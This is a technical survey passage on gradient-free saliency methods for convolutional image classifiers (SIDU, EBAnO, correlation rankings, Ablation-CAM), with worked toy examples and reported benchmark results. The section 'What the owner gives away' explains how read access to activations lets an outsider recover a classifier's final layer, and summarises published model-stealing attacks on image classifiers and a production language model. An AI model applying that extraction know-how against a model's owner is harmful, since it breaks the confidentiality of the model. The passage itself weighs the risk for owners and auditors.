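In the bird example, the two masks are again (1, 0, 0, 0) for the beak and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the water. The beak mask's probabilities are at a distance of 0.089 from the original ones, and the water mask's are at 0.622. With only two masks, both have the same uniqueness, 0.712, so they differ only in the similarity term. The size of that difference depends on σ, for which the SIDU papers give no value, so the table shows results for two values. It also includes the broad channel from the Score-CAM discussion, with the map (3, 0, 3, 3), whose mask leaves the image unchanged.

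| Masks | σ | Weights (beak, water, broad) | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and water | 1 | 0.681, 0.521 | (0.34, 0, 0.26, 0.26) |
| Beak and water | 0.25 | 0.348, 0.005 | (0.17, 0, 0.00, 0.00) |
| All three | 1 | 0.766, 0.977, 0.712 | (0.49, 0, 0.56, 0.56) |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.392, 0.009, 0.712 | (0.37, 0, 0.24, 0.24) |

With three masks and σ = 1, the heatmap is brightest over the water, although the water is the only thing in the image that counts against "bird". The water mask's output differs most from the other two, and this uniqueness outweighs its low similarity. A smaller σ prevents this, but a user has no obvious way to choose one.

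Parola, Jahromi and colleagues adapted SIDU to text classifiers in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*. They describe σ as controlling the similarity term's sensitivity. They square the distance in that term, but the earlier papers don't, so a program that follows this paper and one that follows the earlier papers can give different weights even with the same σ.

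### One heatmap for all classes

The whole distribution shows where lost probability goes. Suppose a classifier has a third class, "boat", and gives an image the probabilities 0.6 for bird, 0.3 for fish and 0.1 for boat. One mask changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and another changes them to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Score-CAM gives both masks the same weight for "bird". SIDU's uniqueness term measures a distance of 0.28 between them, because one mask shifts probability to fish and the other shifts it to boat. With only two classes, the whole distribution adds no information, since one probability determines the other.

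The tradeoff is that SIDU can't make a heatmap for a specific class, as *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (2021) points out. Neither term in the weight depends on which class the user asks about, so the heatmap is the same for "bird" and "fish". Muddamsetty and colleagues nevertheless call it a "class discriminative localization map". In the PyPI package *SIDU*, which implements the method, the function takes a model, a layer and an image, but no class.

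SIDU also doesn't distinguish a rise in probability from a fall. Its weights are never negative, so it can't mark evidence against a prediction. The beak mask raises p(bird) from 0.818 to 0.881, which lowers the mask's similarity score just as an equal fall would. A mask that hides nothing gets the highest possible similarity. This favours large masks, which may partly explain why SIDU's heatmaps tend to cover whole objects.

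The method needs the same access to the layer as Score-CAM and the same number of queries, but it also needs the probability of every class. If an interface returns only the five most likely classes, terms will be missing from every distance it computes.

### Comparisons with gaze, doctors and adversarial noise

Muddamsetty and colleagues compared SIDU with RISE and Grad-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,028 retinal images. The retinal classifier, a ResNet-50 with 94 per cent accuracy, predicted whether an image was good enough for a diagnosis.

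| Images and network | Score | RISE | Grad-CAM | SIDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.636 | 0.629 | 0.658 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Insertion | 0.471 | 0.417 | 0.494 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Deletion | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.131 |
| Retina, ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.752 | 0.913 | 0.879 |
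| Retina, ResNet-50 | Deletion | 0.596 | 0.431 | 0.478 |

SIDU scores best on ImageNet, though its deletion score beats RISE's by less than 0.001 on both networks. Grad-CAM is clearly better on the retinal images. The retinal classifier has only two classes, "good" and "bad", so the full distribution that SIDU uses contains no more information than a single probability.

Two ophthalmologists then compared SIDU and RISE heatmaps for 100 of the retinal images without knowing which method had made each heatmap. The first preferred SIDU for 84 images and RISE for 2, and the second preferred SIDU for 93 and RISE for 5. They found the methods equally good on the rest. They didn't see heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which had done better than both methods on the same kind of image.

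For the comparison with human gaze, five people looked at 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, for three seconds each, and named the object. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the researchers merged the recordings into one gaze map per photograph. They repeated the comparison after adding adversarial noise, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Generating this noise requires gradients, although SIDU doesn't use them. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two maps rank all the pixels in the same order.

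| Heatmap compared with | Noise level | RISE | Grad-CAM | SIDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | none | 0.197 | 0.271 | 0.331 |
| Human gaze | 0.007 | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.331 |
| Human gaze | 0.1 | 0.207 | 0.211 | 0.282 |
| The same method's heatmap without noise | 0.1 | 0.239 | 0.406 | 0.649 |

SIDU also came first on the researchers' two other measures of agreement. People look at an object while naming it, so a method scores better in this comparison, as in the pointing game, for finding the object. Parola and colleagues call this kind of agreement with people plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness. Muddamsetty and colleagues acknowledge that their gaze data cover only ten classes and photographs of single objects.

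SIDU's stability under noise is harder to interpret. In one example from Muddamsetty and colleagues, increasing noise made the network label a flamingo first as an American egret and then as a nematode, a kind of worm. They count it in SIDU's favour that its heatmaps stayed on the object. But if the network's prediction changes, a faithful explanation might have to change too. A heatmap that stays the same could be tracking the object's outline rather than the reasons for the prediction.

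### EBAnO's regions

SIDU and Score-CAM make one mask per channel, and these masks can overlap or nearly coincide. EBAnO divides the image into a few regions that don't overlap. *Explaining deep convolutional models by measuring the influence of interpretable features* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version of EBAnO.

EBAnO first enlarges the activation maps of several late layers to the size of the image. Each pixel then has a list of numbers, one from every channel, called its hypercolumn. For VGG-16, it uses the last five convolutional layers, which have 512 channels each, so each hypercolumn has 2,560 numbers. K-means then divides the pixels into k regions with similar hypercolumns. The clustering doesn't use colour or position, so one region can consist of separate pieces. In an example from *What's in the box?* (Ventura and Cerquitelli, 2019), which presented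 the first version of EBAnO, four pizzas in one photograph formed a single region.

EBAnO blurs one region at a time and queries the classifier, whereas SIDU and Score-CAM keep one area and hide the rest. The two approaches can disagree when the evidence is redundant. If a beak and a wing are each enough for "bird", blurring either one barely changes the output, so EBAnO scores both as unimportant. Keeping only the beak or only the wing would show that each is sufficient. Clustering reduces this problem for similar objects, such as the four pizzas, because they tend to fall into one region and are blurred together.

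The right number of regions, k, differs between images, so EBAnO tries every k from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the largest difference in influence between its most and least influential regions. This takes 54 blurred images plus the original, compared with the 2,048 masks that Score-CAM or SIDU needs for the last block of ResNet-50.

In the bird example, the four cells have the activation vectors (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2). With k = 3, the regions are the beak, the empty cell and the water. With k = 2, the empty cell joins the water. Blacking out an empty cell changes nothing, so the gap is the same for both divisions and the selection rule can't distinguish them.

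### Two influence indices

The first version of EBAnO measured a region's influence as the class probability before blurring the region divided by the probability after. In a photograph of a mouse on floor tiles, the probability of "mouse" was 5.1 per cent. It fell to 1.0 per cent when Ventura and Cerquitelli blurred the outline of the mouse, a ratio of about 5, and rose to 7.5 per cent when they blurred a line between the tiles, a ratio of 0.68. These ratios are hard to compare because regions that raise the class probability can score any value above 1, while those that lower it score between 0 and 1. A second ratio divided this influence by its weighted average over all the predicted classes.

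The current version replaces the first ratio with the normalized perturbation influence relation, or nPIR. If p is the class probability before blurring and q the probability after it,

PIR = (p − q) · (p/q + q/p)

nPIR = PIR / (1 + |PIR|).

The first factor of PIR measures the absolute change and the second measures the relative change. The last step maps the result to a range from −1 to 1, where positive values mean the region supports the class. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 scores 0.30, while a fall from 0.2 to 0 scores 1, although both are falls of 0.2.

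The second index, nPIRP, measures precision, meaning how far a region's influence is specific to the class of interest. It compares two quantities:

own = p_c · |nPIR_c|

others = the sum of p_k · max(0, nPIR_k) over all other classes k.

Here p_c and p_k are the original probabilities. Replacing p with "own" and q with "others" in the two formulas above gives nPIRP. It is near 1 if the region matters only to the chosen class and negative if the region supports other classes more than the chosen one.

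The next table applies both indices to the bird image, with black in place of blur.

| Hidden region | p(bird) afterwards | nPIR for bird | nPIRP for bird | nPIR for fish | nPIRP for fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.378 | +0.54 | 1 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| Empty cell | 0.818 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0.881 | −0.11 | 0.24 | +0.12 | 1 |

Unlike SIDU, EBAnO marks the water as evidence against "bird" and gives "fish" its own explanation. No gradients or write access are involved.

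The precision index is more useful with many classes. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a pizza "bottlecap", with a probability of 0.42 against 0.28 for "pizza". According to Ventura and colleagues, the rim of the pizza was the main support for "bottlecap", with an nPIR close to 1. For "pizza", the topping had an nPIR close to 1 and the crust about 0.5, but the crust also supported other labels, so its nPIRP was negative. They conclude that the network had not learned to associate the crust with one class.

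nPIR can be misleading when probabilities are very small. If hiding a region raises a class's probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the index is −0.71, which indicates a stronger influence than the beak's on "bird". Ventura and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest keeping only two decimal places. That works when both probabilities round to zero, but here only the first does, and the index becomes −1, its most extreme value.

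### How EBAnO compared with other methods

Ventura and colleagues compared EBAnO with Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of an image. In each of 150 ImageNet images, they blurred the region that each method rated most influential and measured the fall in the classifier's accuracy. On VGG-16, blurring EBAnO's region, which covered 31 per cent of the image on average, cut accuracy from 77 per cent to 6 per cent. Blurring the top 33 per cent according to Grad-CAM cut it to 17 per cent, and blurring a similar area chosen by LIME cut it to 33 per cent. EBAnO also produced the largest fall on the three other networks.

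This test favours EBAnO in the same way that Average Drop favours Score-CAM. EBAnO chooses its top region by blurring regions and looking for a large fall in probability, and the test then blurs that region again. Black, white and average-colour fills gave similar results, so the advantage isn't specific to blurring.

Comparing the regions with boxes drawn around the objects avoids this circularity. On VGG-16, 78 per cent of EBAnO's region lay inside the box, compared with 63 per cent of a Grad-CAM region of similar size. On InceptionResNetV2, Grad-CAM did better, at 82 per cent to EBAnO's 77, but its region was somewhat smaller, and smaller regions fit inside boxes more easily.

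In an online survey, 60 people chose the clearest explanations for 12 correctly classified images and could pick more than one method per image. They picked EBAnO 439 times, Grad-CAM 242 times and LIME 156 times. Ventura and colleagues noticed that people judged an explanation partly by how neatly it divided the picture, which again measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

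On a laptop, one VGG-16 explanation took 25 seconds with EBAnO, 1.6 seconds with Grad-CAM and 384 seconds with LIME.

### EBAnO with a single layer

EBAnO uses several layers, which is a problem for an explainer who can read only one. Ventura and Cerquitelli argue that the last layer alone is too coarse to give understandable regions, and that earlier layers have too much detail and too little meaning, so they combined ten layers of VGG-16.

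Most of the method still works with one layer. K-means can cluster a single layer's activation vectors as it does hypercolumns, and both indices need only the output probabilities and a division of the image into regions. The main loss is sharpness at the region borders. A 7 by 7 layer divides a 224-pixel image into cells 32 pixels wide, and a 14 by 14 layer into cells 16 pixels wide. On VGG-16 the loss should be modest, because the finest of the five layers the current version uses has a 28 by 28 grid, with cells 8 pixels wide. Someone who can choose the layer could pick one slightly before the end of the network for sharper borders.

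### Concepts shared across images

EBAnO clusters every image separately, so region 3 in one photograph is unrelated to region 3 in another. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) instead runs k-means once per class on the activation vectors of the training images. Each cluster centre, or prototype, represents a pattern that recurs in that class, such as a patch of sky or a type of plumage. For a new image, the method assigns each position of the layer's grid to the nearest prototype, which gives a map of regions whose labels mean the same in every image. The user can look up the training patches closest to each prototype.

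The prototypes can also classify images. The method assigns each image to the class whose prototypes are matched to the most positions. Boubekki and Clemmensen used this to test how much class information the prototypes keep at different depths of a ResNet34. They used five prototypes per class for MNIST (handwritten digits) and STL10 (photographs), and ten for CUB-200 (bird species). The table gives accuracy on test images.

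| Classifier | MNIST | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet34 | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Prototypes from the last block (B4) | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Prototypes from the last three blocks (B234) | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Adding earlier blocks makes the regions finer but lowers accuracy by up to 22 percentage points compared with the last block alone. This is encouraging for an explainer that uses a single layer, since the last block keeps most of the information about the class. However, these figures measure agreement with the correct labels. They don't show how often the prototypes reproduce the network's own answer, because two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

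Counting positions can also give the wrong class. If the beak vector (4, 0) is a prototype for "bird" and the water vector (0, 2) is one for "fish", the bird image has one position for "bird" and three for "fish", because the empty cell (0, 0) is also closer to the water vector. Positions in a deep layer respond to a large part of the image, so even a background position often carries information about the object. That may be why using the last block alone works so much better than combining it with earlier blocks.

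The method needs read access and labelled training images, or at least similar ones. Boubekki and Clemmensen name the computational demands of k-means on large datasets as the main limitation, though their early results suggest that a subset of the images is enough. The map of concepts is made without gradients, weights or output probabilities, so it doesn't show which concepts influenced the prediction. To show this, Boubekki and Clemmensen compare each position's activation vector with the final layer's weights for a class and average the result within each region, which requires access to those weights. Someone without that access could instead blur each region and compute EBAnO's indices from the change in the output probabilities.

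## Relating activations to outputs across many images

Score-CAM, SIDU and EBAnO read the chosen layer once per image, then hide parts of the image to find out which ones matter. An explainer with read access can also record the layer on every run and pair each set of activations with the output probabilities for the same image. Across many pairs, some channels are high whenever the network favours a class, and others are low. These patterns are usually only weak evidence of what the tail does, but for one very common kind of tail, the pairs determine the weights exactly, apart from an amount that all classes share.

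### Correlating each neuron with the output

Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, collected their pairs from noisy copies of a single image. They made 50 copies and multiplied every pixel by a random number close to 1. They then ranked the neurons of each layer (a neuron here is one channel) by the size of the correlation between activation and output:

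r = |Σ (a_i − ā)(o_i − ō)| / √(Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (o_i − ō)²).

Here a_i is the neuron's activation on copy i, o_i is the network's output on that copy, and ā and ō are their averages over the copies. The result is 1 if activation and output always change in proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. A channel produces a grid of values, so the user must first reduce it to one number, such as its mean.

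A second ranking, activation precision, places neurons higher when their activation varies less between the copies. Every copy shows the same object, so a neuron that detects something general about it should hardly react to the noise.

Lengerich and colleagues tried both rankings on a VGG-16 network they had trained to tell images with people from images without. They took the top five neurons in each of seven middle layers and traced each one back to a patch of the image using a deconvolutional network, which runs the classifier's filters in reverse and therefore needs its weights. The rankings don't need the weights, and someone without them could enlarge the neuron's activation map instead.

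They checked by eye whether each patch showed part of a person. They also trained a small classifier on the patches alone to see how much the patches revealed about the class. The table includes two simpler rankings of neurons, one by summed activation on the original image and one by summed outgoing weight.

| Ranking | Top 5 patches that show the person | Patch classifier's accuracy, top 5 | Patch classifier's accuracy, top 20 |
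|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 94% | 60.7% | 70.3% |
| Sum of activations | 92% | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Correlation with output | 93% | 70.5% | 93.1% |
| Activation precision | 96% | 94.0% | 90.1% |

The first column comes from only five test images, or 175 patches per ranking, so one percentage point is about two patches. With the top five patches, correlation did no better than adding up the activations, which doesn't use the outputs. With the top 20, the patch classifier based on correlation was more accurate than the other three in the table. A further ranking, by the variance of a neuron's outgoing weights, did slightly better, at 94.8 per cent.

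### Why correlation is not influence

Lengerich and colleagues say the correlated neurons have a large influence on the output. Their evidence is that the sets of neurons selected using the two rankings became more similar as the network's accuracy improved during training. They didn't switch off any of the selected neurons to see whether the output changed.

The bird network illustrates the difference. Its log-odds of bird against fish are 2·a1 − 0.5·a2, where a1 and a2 are the means of the beak and water maps. Suppose it also has a third channel that copies the beak channel but has no effect on the tail's output. The table gives each channel's signed correlation with the log-odds for three ways of varying the image.

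| What varies between copies | Beak (weight +2) | Water (weight −0.5) | Unused copy of beak (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel separately | +0.98 | −0.17 | +0.98 |
| Brightness of the whole image | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only the water | undefined | −1 | undefined |

Adding separate noise to every pixel, as in the experiment, gives the right results for the beak and water channels but ranks the unused channel equal first. When the brightness of the whole image varies, the beak and water channels rise and fall together, so the water channel has a perfect positive correlation with the log-odds even though it lowers them. When only the water varies, its channel gets the highest possible rank, even though each unit of it has a quarter of the beak channel's effect.

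Channels in a real layer often have correlated activations, because their kernels cover the same patches of the layer below. With only 50 copies, channels can also correlate with the output by chance. Among 512 independent channels unrelated to the output, the highest such correlation would typically exceed 0.4.

### Rules for what a channel responds to

Correlation can still be a first step in choosing which channels to study. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) used it this way in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, for classifiers of crops, weeds and plant diseases. Earlier work had shown that such classifiers can often identify the class from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that usually contains only background. On one dataset of crops and weeds, accuracy on these patches averaged 91 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.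 Dalal and colleagues wanted to know what the channels respond to in the patches.

The researchers ran patches from five datasets through four network designs and averaged each activation map to one number. In each layer, they first dropped the quarter of channels that varied least. They then kept the 100 channels whose activation correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with the network's confidence in its prediction, and from those the 50 that varied most. For the last block of a ResNet-50, this reduced 2,048 channels to 50.

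Confidence is a less specific target than the probability of a fixed class. In the bird network, a beak alone with a1 = 1 gives "bird" a probability of 0.881, and water alone with a2 = 4 gives "fish" the same probability. Activation in either channel can therefore accompany high confidence, although the two channels push the prediction in opposite directions.

The next step, Concept Induction, searches for a logical rule that separates two groups of examples. For each channel, one group held the patches whose activation was at least 80 per cent of the channel's maximum, and the other held those whose activation was above zero but no more than 20 per cent of it. The rules could use standard measurements of a patch, such as the strength of its edges or the coarseness of its texture, each divided into intervals. For instance, a rule might require a certain texture measurement to lie between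 0.105 and 0.150.

Dalal and colleagues checked the rules on the 30 per cent of patches they had set aside. A combination of one channel and one family of measurements counted as validated if it met two criteria. The channel had to be significantly more active on patches that fitted the rule than on other patches, and a random patch that fitted the rule had to activate it more than a random other patch at least about two times in three. Of 105,000 combinations, 48,013 reached this test and 13,164 of those passed (27.4 per cent). Chance doesn't explain this result, because about 47 per cent met the significance criterion regardless of margin, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected by chance.

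The share that passed fell with depth, from an average of 40.2 per cent in middle layers to 26.9 per cent in later ones and 12.0 per cent in the deepest. Part of this fall may come from the choice of measurements. Dalal and colleagues used a language model to choose which families to test at which layers, and they tested the two most successful, edges and Gabor filters (which detect stripes of a given width and direction), only on the middle layers. But they tested Tamura features, a family of texture measurements, at all three depths, and the share that passed still fell, from 55.2 to 46.6 to 33.6 per cent. Simple measurements of edges and texture therefore seem to describe deep channels poorly, which matters because most heatmap methods use the deepest layer.

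The rules describe what activates a channel but not how the tail processes it. The share of validated pairs ranged from 19.2 per cent, for a cassava dataset where the classifiers depended strongly on background, to 40.5 per cent, for a sugarcane disease dataset where they depended on it only moderately. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations don't show which features influence a classification, and suggest changing the features in a controlled way to find out.

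The method needs no weights or gradients, and it uses no class labels to choose channels or search for rules. It does need many images of the kind the classifier handles. Dalal and colleagues cut their patches from the datasets they had trained the networks on, but someone without that data could in principle use similar photographs.

### Recovering the final layer

Correlation looks at one channel at a time, which is why it confuses channels that move together. Fitting all the channels at once can separate them, and if the tail is simple enough, the fit is exact. In many convolutional classifiers, the tail averages each activation map and passes the K averages through a single linear layer and softmax. According to *Soft-CAM* (2025), the usual design is average pooling followed by one or more linear layers. With one such layer, the logit of class c is

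z_c = b_c + w_c1·a_1 + w_c2·a_2 + … + w_cK·a_K,

where b_c is a constant. The log-odds of two classes equal the difference of their logits, so for classes c and d

log(p_c / p_d) = (b_c − b_d) + (w_c1 − w_d1)·a_1 + … + (w_cK − w_dK)·a_K.

The explainer can compute the left side from the probabilities and read a_1 to a_K from the layer, leaving K weight differences and one constant unknown. Each image gives one linear equation, so K + 1 images are enough to find all the unknowns if the equations are independent (none follows from the others).

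The bird network has two channels and needs three images.

| Image | a1 | a2 | p(bird) | Log-odds of bird against fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Beak without water | 1 | 0 | 0.881 | 2 |
| Beak and water | 1 | 1 | 0.818 | 1.5 |

The black image shows that the constant is 0. The second image gives the beak a weight of 2, and the drop from 2 to 1.5 gives the water a weight of −0.5. These are the true differences, 2 − 0 for the beak and 0.5 − 1 for the water. If the only images had been (1, 1) and (2, 2), with log-odds of 1.5 and 3, the weights 0 and 1.5 would have fitted as well as 2 and −0.5. No calculation can separate the effects of channels that vary together in every image, so the explainer needs a varied set of images.

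The same images can be used for every pair of classes, because each query returns the probabilities of all the classes. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 channels and 1,000 classes, 2,049 suitable images give 999 × 2,049 numbers, or about two million. The images don't need labels or have to come from the training data.

Rounding the probabilities makes the result less exact, especially when they are near 0 or 1, so images with intermediate probabilities are more useful. A least-squares fit to more than K + 1 images averages out some of the error.

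Extra images also test whether the tail is linear. For a bird image with a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, the weights above predict log-odds of 3.5, or a p(bird) of 0.971. If the classifier returns a clearly different p(bird), the formula for the tail is wrong.

### An exact map of one class against another

The weight differences make it possible to divide the log-odds among the cells of the layer. Each cell's share is the sum over channels of weight difference times activation, divided by the number of cells. For the bird image this gives

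(2·A1 − 0.5·A2) / 4 = (2, 0, −0.25, −0.25).

The four cells add up to 1.5, which equals the log-odds of bird against fish. In a network with a constant term, they would add up to the log-odds minus that constant. The map is the difference between two maps from the original CAM method, which takes its weights directly from the network.

This map shows the water as evidence against "bird", which Score-CAM's final ReLU would remove. It also uses no masked images and no baseline. On a ResNet-50, Score-CAM needs 2,049 passes for every image it explains. This method needs about that many passes once, and then a single pass per image gives the activations for a map of any two classes.

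The probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant shared by all classes, so the map always compares classes. With a thousand classes, a user may prefer to compare one class with the average of all of them, which also cancels the constant.

The map is exact only for the tail of the network. A cell in a deep layer depends on a large part of the image, so a high value at the top left of the map can come from evidence elsewhere in the image.

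### Tails with more than one layer

The derivation fails if the tail contains a nonlinear step before softmax, such as a ReLU between two dense layers, because the effect of a channel then depends on the values of the others. Suppose another network has the log-odds

2·a1 − 0.5·a2 − 3·max(0, a1 + a2 − 2).

The last term is zero for all three images in the table, so the explainer would recover the same weights as before. But for the image with a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, the log-odds are 0.5 instead of 3.5, and p(bird) is 0.622 instead of 0.971. A map built from the recovered weights would be wrong for this image.

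The derivation doesn't apply to VGG-16 because that network ends in three dense layers. It also fails for almost any layer before the last convolutional one, because the rest of the network includes further convolutions and ReLUs. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) recommends the last layer before average pooling and a dense layer for the same reason, since only a linear classifier has the same derivative everywhere.

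More images don't necessarily solve the problem, because an explainer with read access to an image classifier sees the tail's behaviour only at combinations of activations that some image produces. It can't choose the combinations itself. A toy language model in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) illustrates a similar difficulty. The model had a small nonlinear block below its final layer, and 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the block's first matrix could change without affecting the outputs, because the model's inputs never exercised them.

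### Published methods with this access

An explainer can still train a substitute for a nonlinear tail on the recorded pairs. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) do something similar in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*. They summarise one layer's features as a small set of typical patterns for each class and train a substitute to predict the same top class as the original. Two more small networks then build the explanation as a sequence of these patterns. They take turns choosing, one for the top class and one for the runner-up, until they agree or their choices add little new.

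Kori and colleagues report that the method was more faithful than conventional methods on two classifiers of animal and human faces. But the choices explain the substitute, so they are only as faithful to the classifier as the substitute is. Training also uses the images in the classifier's own dataset.

No published method seems to start from exactly one layer's activations and the output probabilities, with neither weights nor training data. Score-CAM can work with this access, but Wang and colleagues designed it to avoid gradients rather than to suit an outsider. Other methods come close:

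- *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) splits the classifier at one layer but uses labelled training images.
- *GLANCE* (2022) explains a classifier through its internal features but aligns them with features that people have defined.
- Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020), in *MACE*, extract concepts from activation maps and estimate how relevant each one is to the prediction.
- *Explaining Neural Networks Without Access to Training Data* covers the opposite case, with no training data but all the network's parameters.

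The gap may exist partly because researchers tend to treat access to a model's internals as all or nothing. *UNBOX* (2026), for example, lists activations with weights and gradients among the things a user of a commercial interface can't see.

### What the owner gives away

An owner who lets outsiders read the last convolutional layer's activations may also be letting them recover the layer after it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) defines model stealing as an attack on a model's confidentiality that copies at least part of its behaviour or obtains information about its design or weights. Recovering the final layer fits this definition, even if the only purpose is to produce a heatmap.

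The technique isn't new. A linear layer followed by softmax is a logistic regression on the channel means, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dates the exact extraction of logistic regression models to 2016.

Outputs alone can also reveal a model's final layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes recovering this layer from a commercial language model through its public interface. As Khilar explains, the attack works because such a model has far more outputs than hidden values, so the outputs occupy only a small part of the output space. The attack recovers the weights only up to a rotation, since rotating the hidden values and the weights together leaves every output unchanged. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 1,000 outputs and 2,048 channel means, so the attack cannot work on it. Reading the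 hidden values directly removes both the rotation ambiguity and the need for more outputs than hidden values.

Withholding activations still leaves the weights at risk. Liu and colleagues recovered both the architecture and the weights of convolutional networks from outputs alone, even when the interface returned only the top label. Their attack searches for inputs at which a neuron is about to switch on or off, and infers the weights from how the output's slope changes there. By comparison, recovering the final layer from activations takes only ordinary photographs and a system of linear equations.

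The final layer is of limited use without the earlier layers, which turn an image into activations. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports no immediate practical consequences of learning the one layer it recovered. Losing the final layer matters more if the earlier layers are public, as when a company trains only a small classifier on top of a freely available network. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) describes an attack that identifies the public network behind a service. Copies of image classifiers built on the right network performed 2 to 20 times better than copies trained from scratch. If the company left the public network unchanged, the attacker can already compute the activations, so read access to them reveals nothing new, and the final layer completes the copy.

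Activations can also help an attacker copy the earlier layers. In one experiment, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) reconstructed a small network from as few as nine inputs using the activations of every hidden layer, and from about 31 using only the final outputs. A single layer's activations would presumably help less.

An owner could make the weights harder to steal by adding noise to the outputs or limiting the number of queries. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered weights grew only in proportion to the noise, so a small amount of noise gives little protection. For a layer with 2,048 channels, each pair of classes has 2,049 unknowns, and a limit of 500 images would leave at least 1,549 of them undetermined. But either measure also degrades an honest auditor's map, because the auditor solves the same equations as a thief.

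The owner could instead compute the heatmaps and release only those. Heatmaps reveal less than raw activations, but Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) warn in *AUTOLYCUS* that explanations can make a model easier to copy, and they cite earlier attacks that used class activation maps against image classifiers.

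## Ablation-CAM and ReciproCAM: editing the layer and rerunning the rest

An explainer that can edit a layer's activations can run the rest of the network on combinations of activations that no image produces. Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time. ReciproCAM keeps one spatial position at a time and blanks the rest. Both compute importance from the resulting class scores, without gradients.

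### What write access adds

Editing a layer's activations and rerunning the rest of the network can distinguish the effects of channels that are always active together. Two reruns are enough to do this for the bird network with an unused copy of the beak channel. Setting the copy to zero leaves p(bird) at 0.818, while setting the beak channel to zero lowers it to 0.378.

Being able to edit the activations also makes it easier to recover a linear final layer. The explainer can run the rest of the network with all the activations set to zero, then with one channel active at a time, instead of looking for thousands of suitably varied images.

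Anyone who runs the model in an ordinary framework can change a layer's activations. PyTorch, for example, lets users attach a function to a layer that replaces its output before the next layer receives it. An engineer who splits a compiled model in two can also change the activations passed between the halves. In some products, a camera computes the first layers and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. Whoever controls the camera can send altered activations. A prediction service that accepts only images doesn't let users change activations directly.

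The network has to be split at a point that all the information passes through. ResNets have shortcuts that carry activations around some layers, so editing a layer inside a block leaves another route to the output unchanged. Splitting the network at the output of a whole block is safer.

### Ablation-CAM: removing one channel

Ablation means removing part of a system to find out what it contributes. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, applied this to channels. The explainer records the layer's activation maps, sets one map to zero and runs the tail. If g_c is the tail's score for class c, the weight of channel k is the relative fall in that score:

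w_k = (g_c(A) − g_c(A without channel k)) / g_c(A).

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the activation maps after ReLU, as in Score-CAM.

For the bird image, removing the beak channel lowers p(bird) from 0.818 to 0.378, so its weight is 0.538. Removing the water channel raises p(bird) to 0.881, so its weight is −0.077. The weighted sum is (2.15, 0, −0.15, −0.15), which ReLU changes to (2.15, 0, 0, 0). The unused copy of the beak channel would get a weight of zero, unlike in Score-CAM.

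The weights depend on which score the explainer uses. With logits, they are 0.8 for the beak and 0.2 for the water, so the water appears to support "bird". A negative logit also reverses the sign of the weights. If removing a channel lowers the logit from −1 to −2, the channel supports the class, but dividing by −1 gives it a weight of −1. Someone who has only the output probabilities can avoid both problems by using the undivided fall in log-odds as the weight. In the example, this is 2 for the beak and −0.5 for the water.

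Log-odds also help when the classifier is almost certain. According to Feng and colleagues, Desai and Ramaswamy argue that Ablation-CAM is immune to saturation, where a nearly flat response makes gradients misleading. But removing one channel may not move the classifier out of the flat region. If the removal lowers the log-odds from 20 to 18, the probability barely changes, and the drop of 2 is visible only if the output has not been rounded.

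### Ablation-CAM against gradient methods

In the supplement to their paper, Desai and Ramaswamy compared Ablation-CAM with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet validation images. They kept the same number of top-ranked pixels for every method, so a method couldn't do better just by highlighting a larger area. The table gives the average percentage drop in the classifier's confidence, where lower is better.

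| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.85 | 43.36 | 60.01 |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 34.45 | 40.28 | 53.29 |
| AlexNet | 30% | 77.19 | 81.32 | 79.34 |
| AlexNet | 50% | 76.62 | 80.42 | 79.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01 | 31.70 | not tested |

Ablation-CAM outperforms Grad-CAM by about four to six points on VGG-16 and AlexNet, and by less than one point on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ did much worse than Grad-CAM, although the Grad-CAM++ paper had reported the opposite. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute that earlier result to the larger areas Grad-CAM++ highlights.

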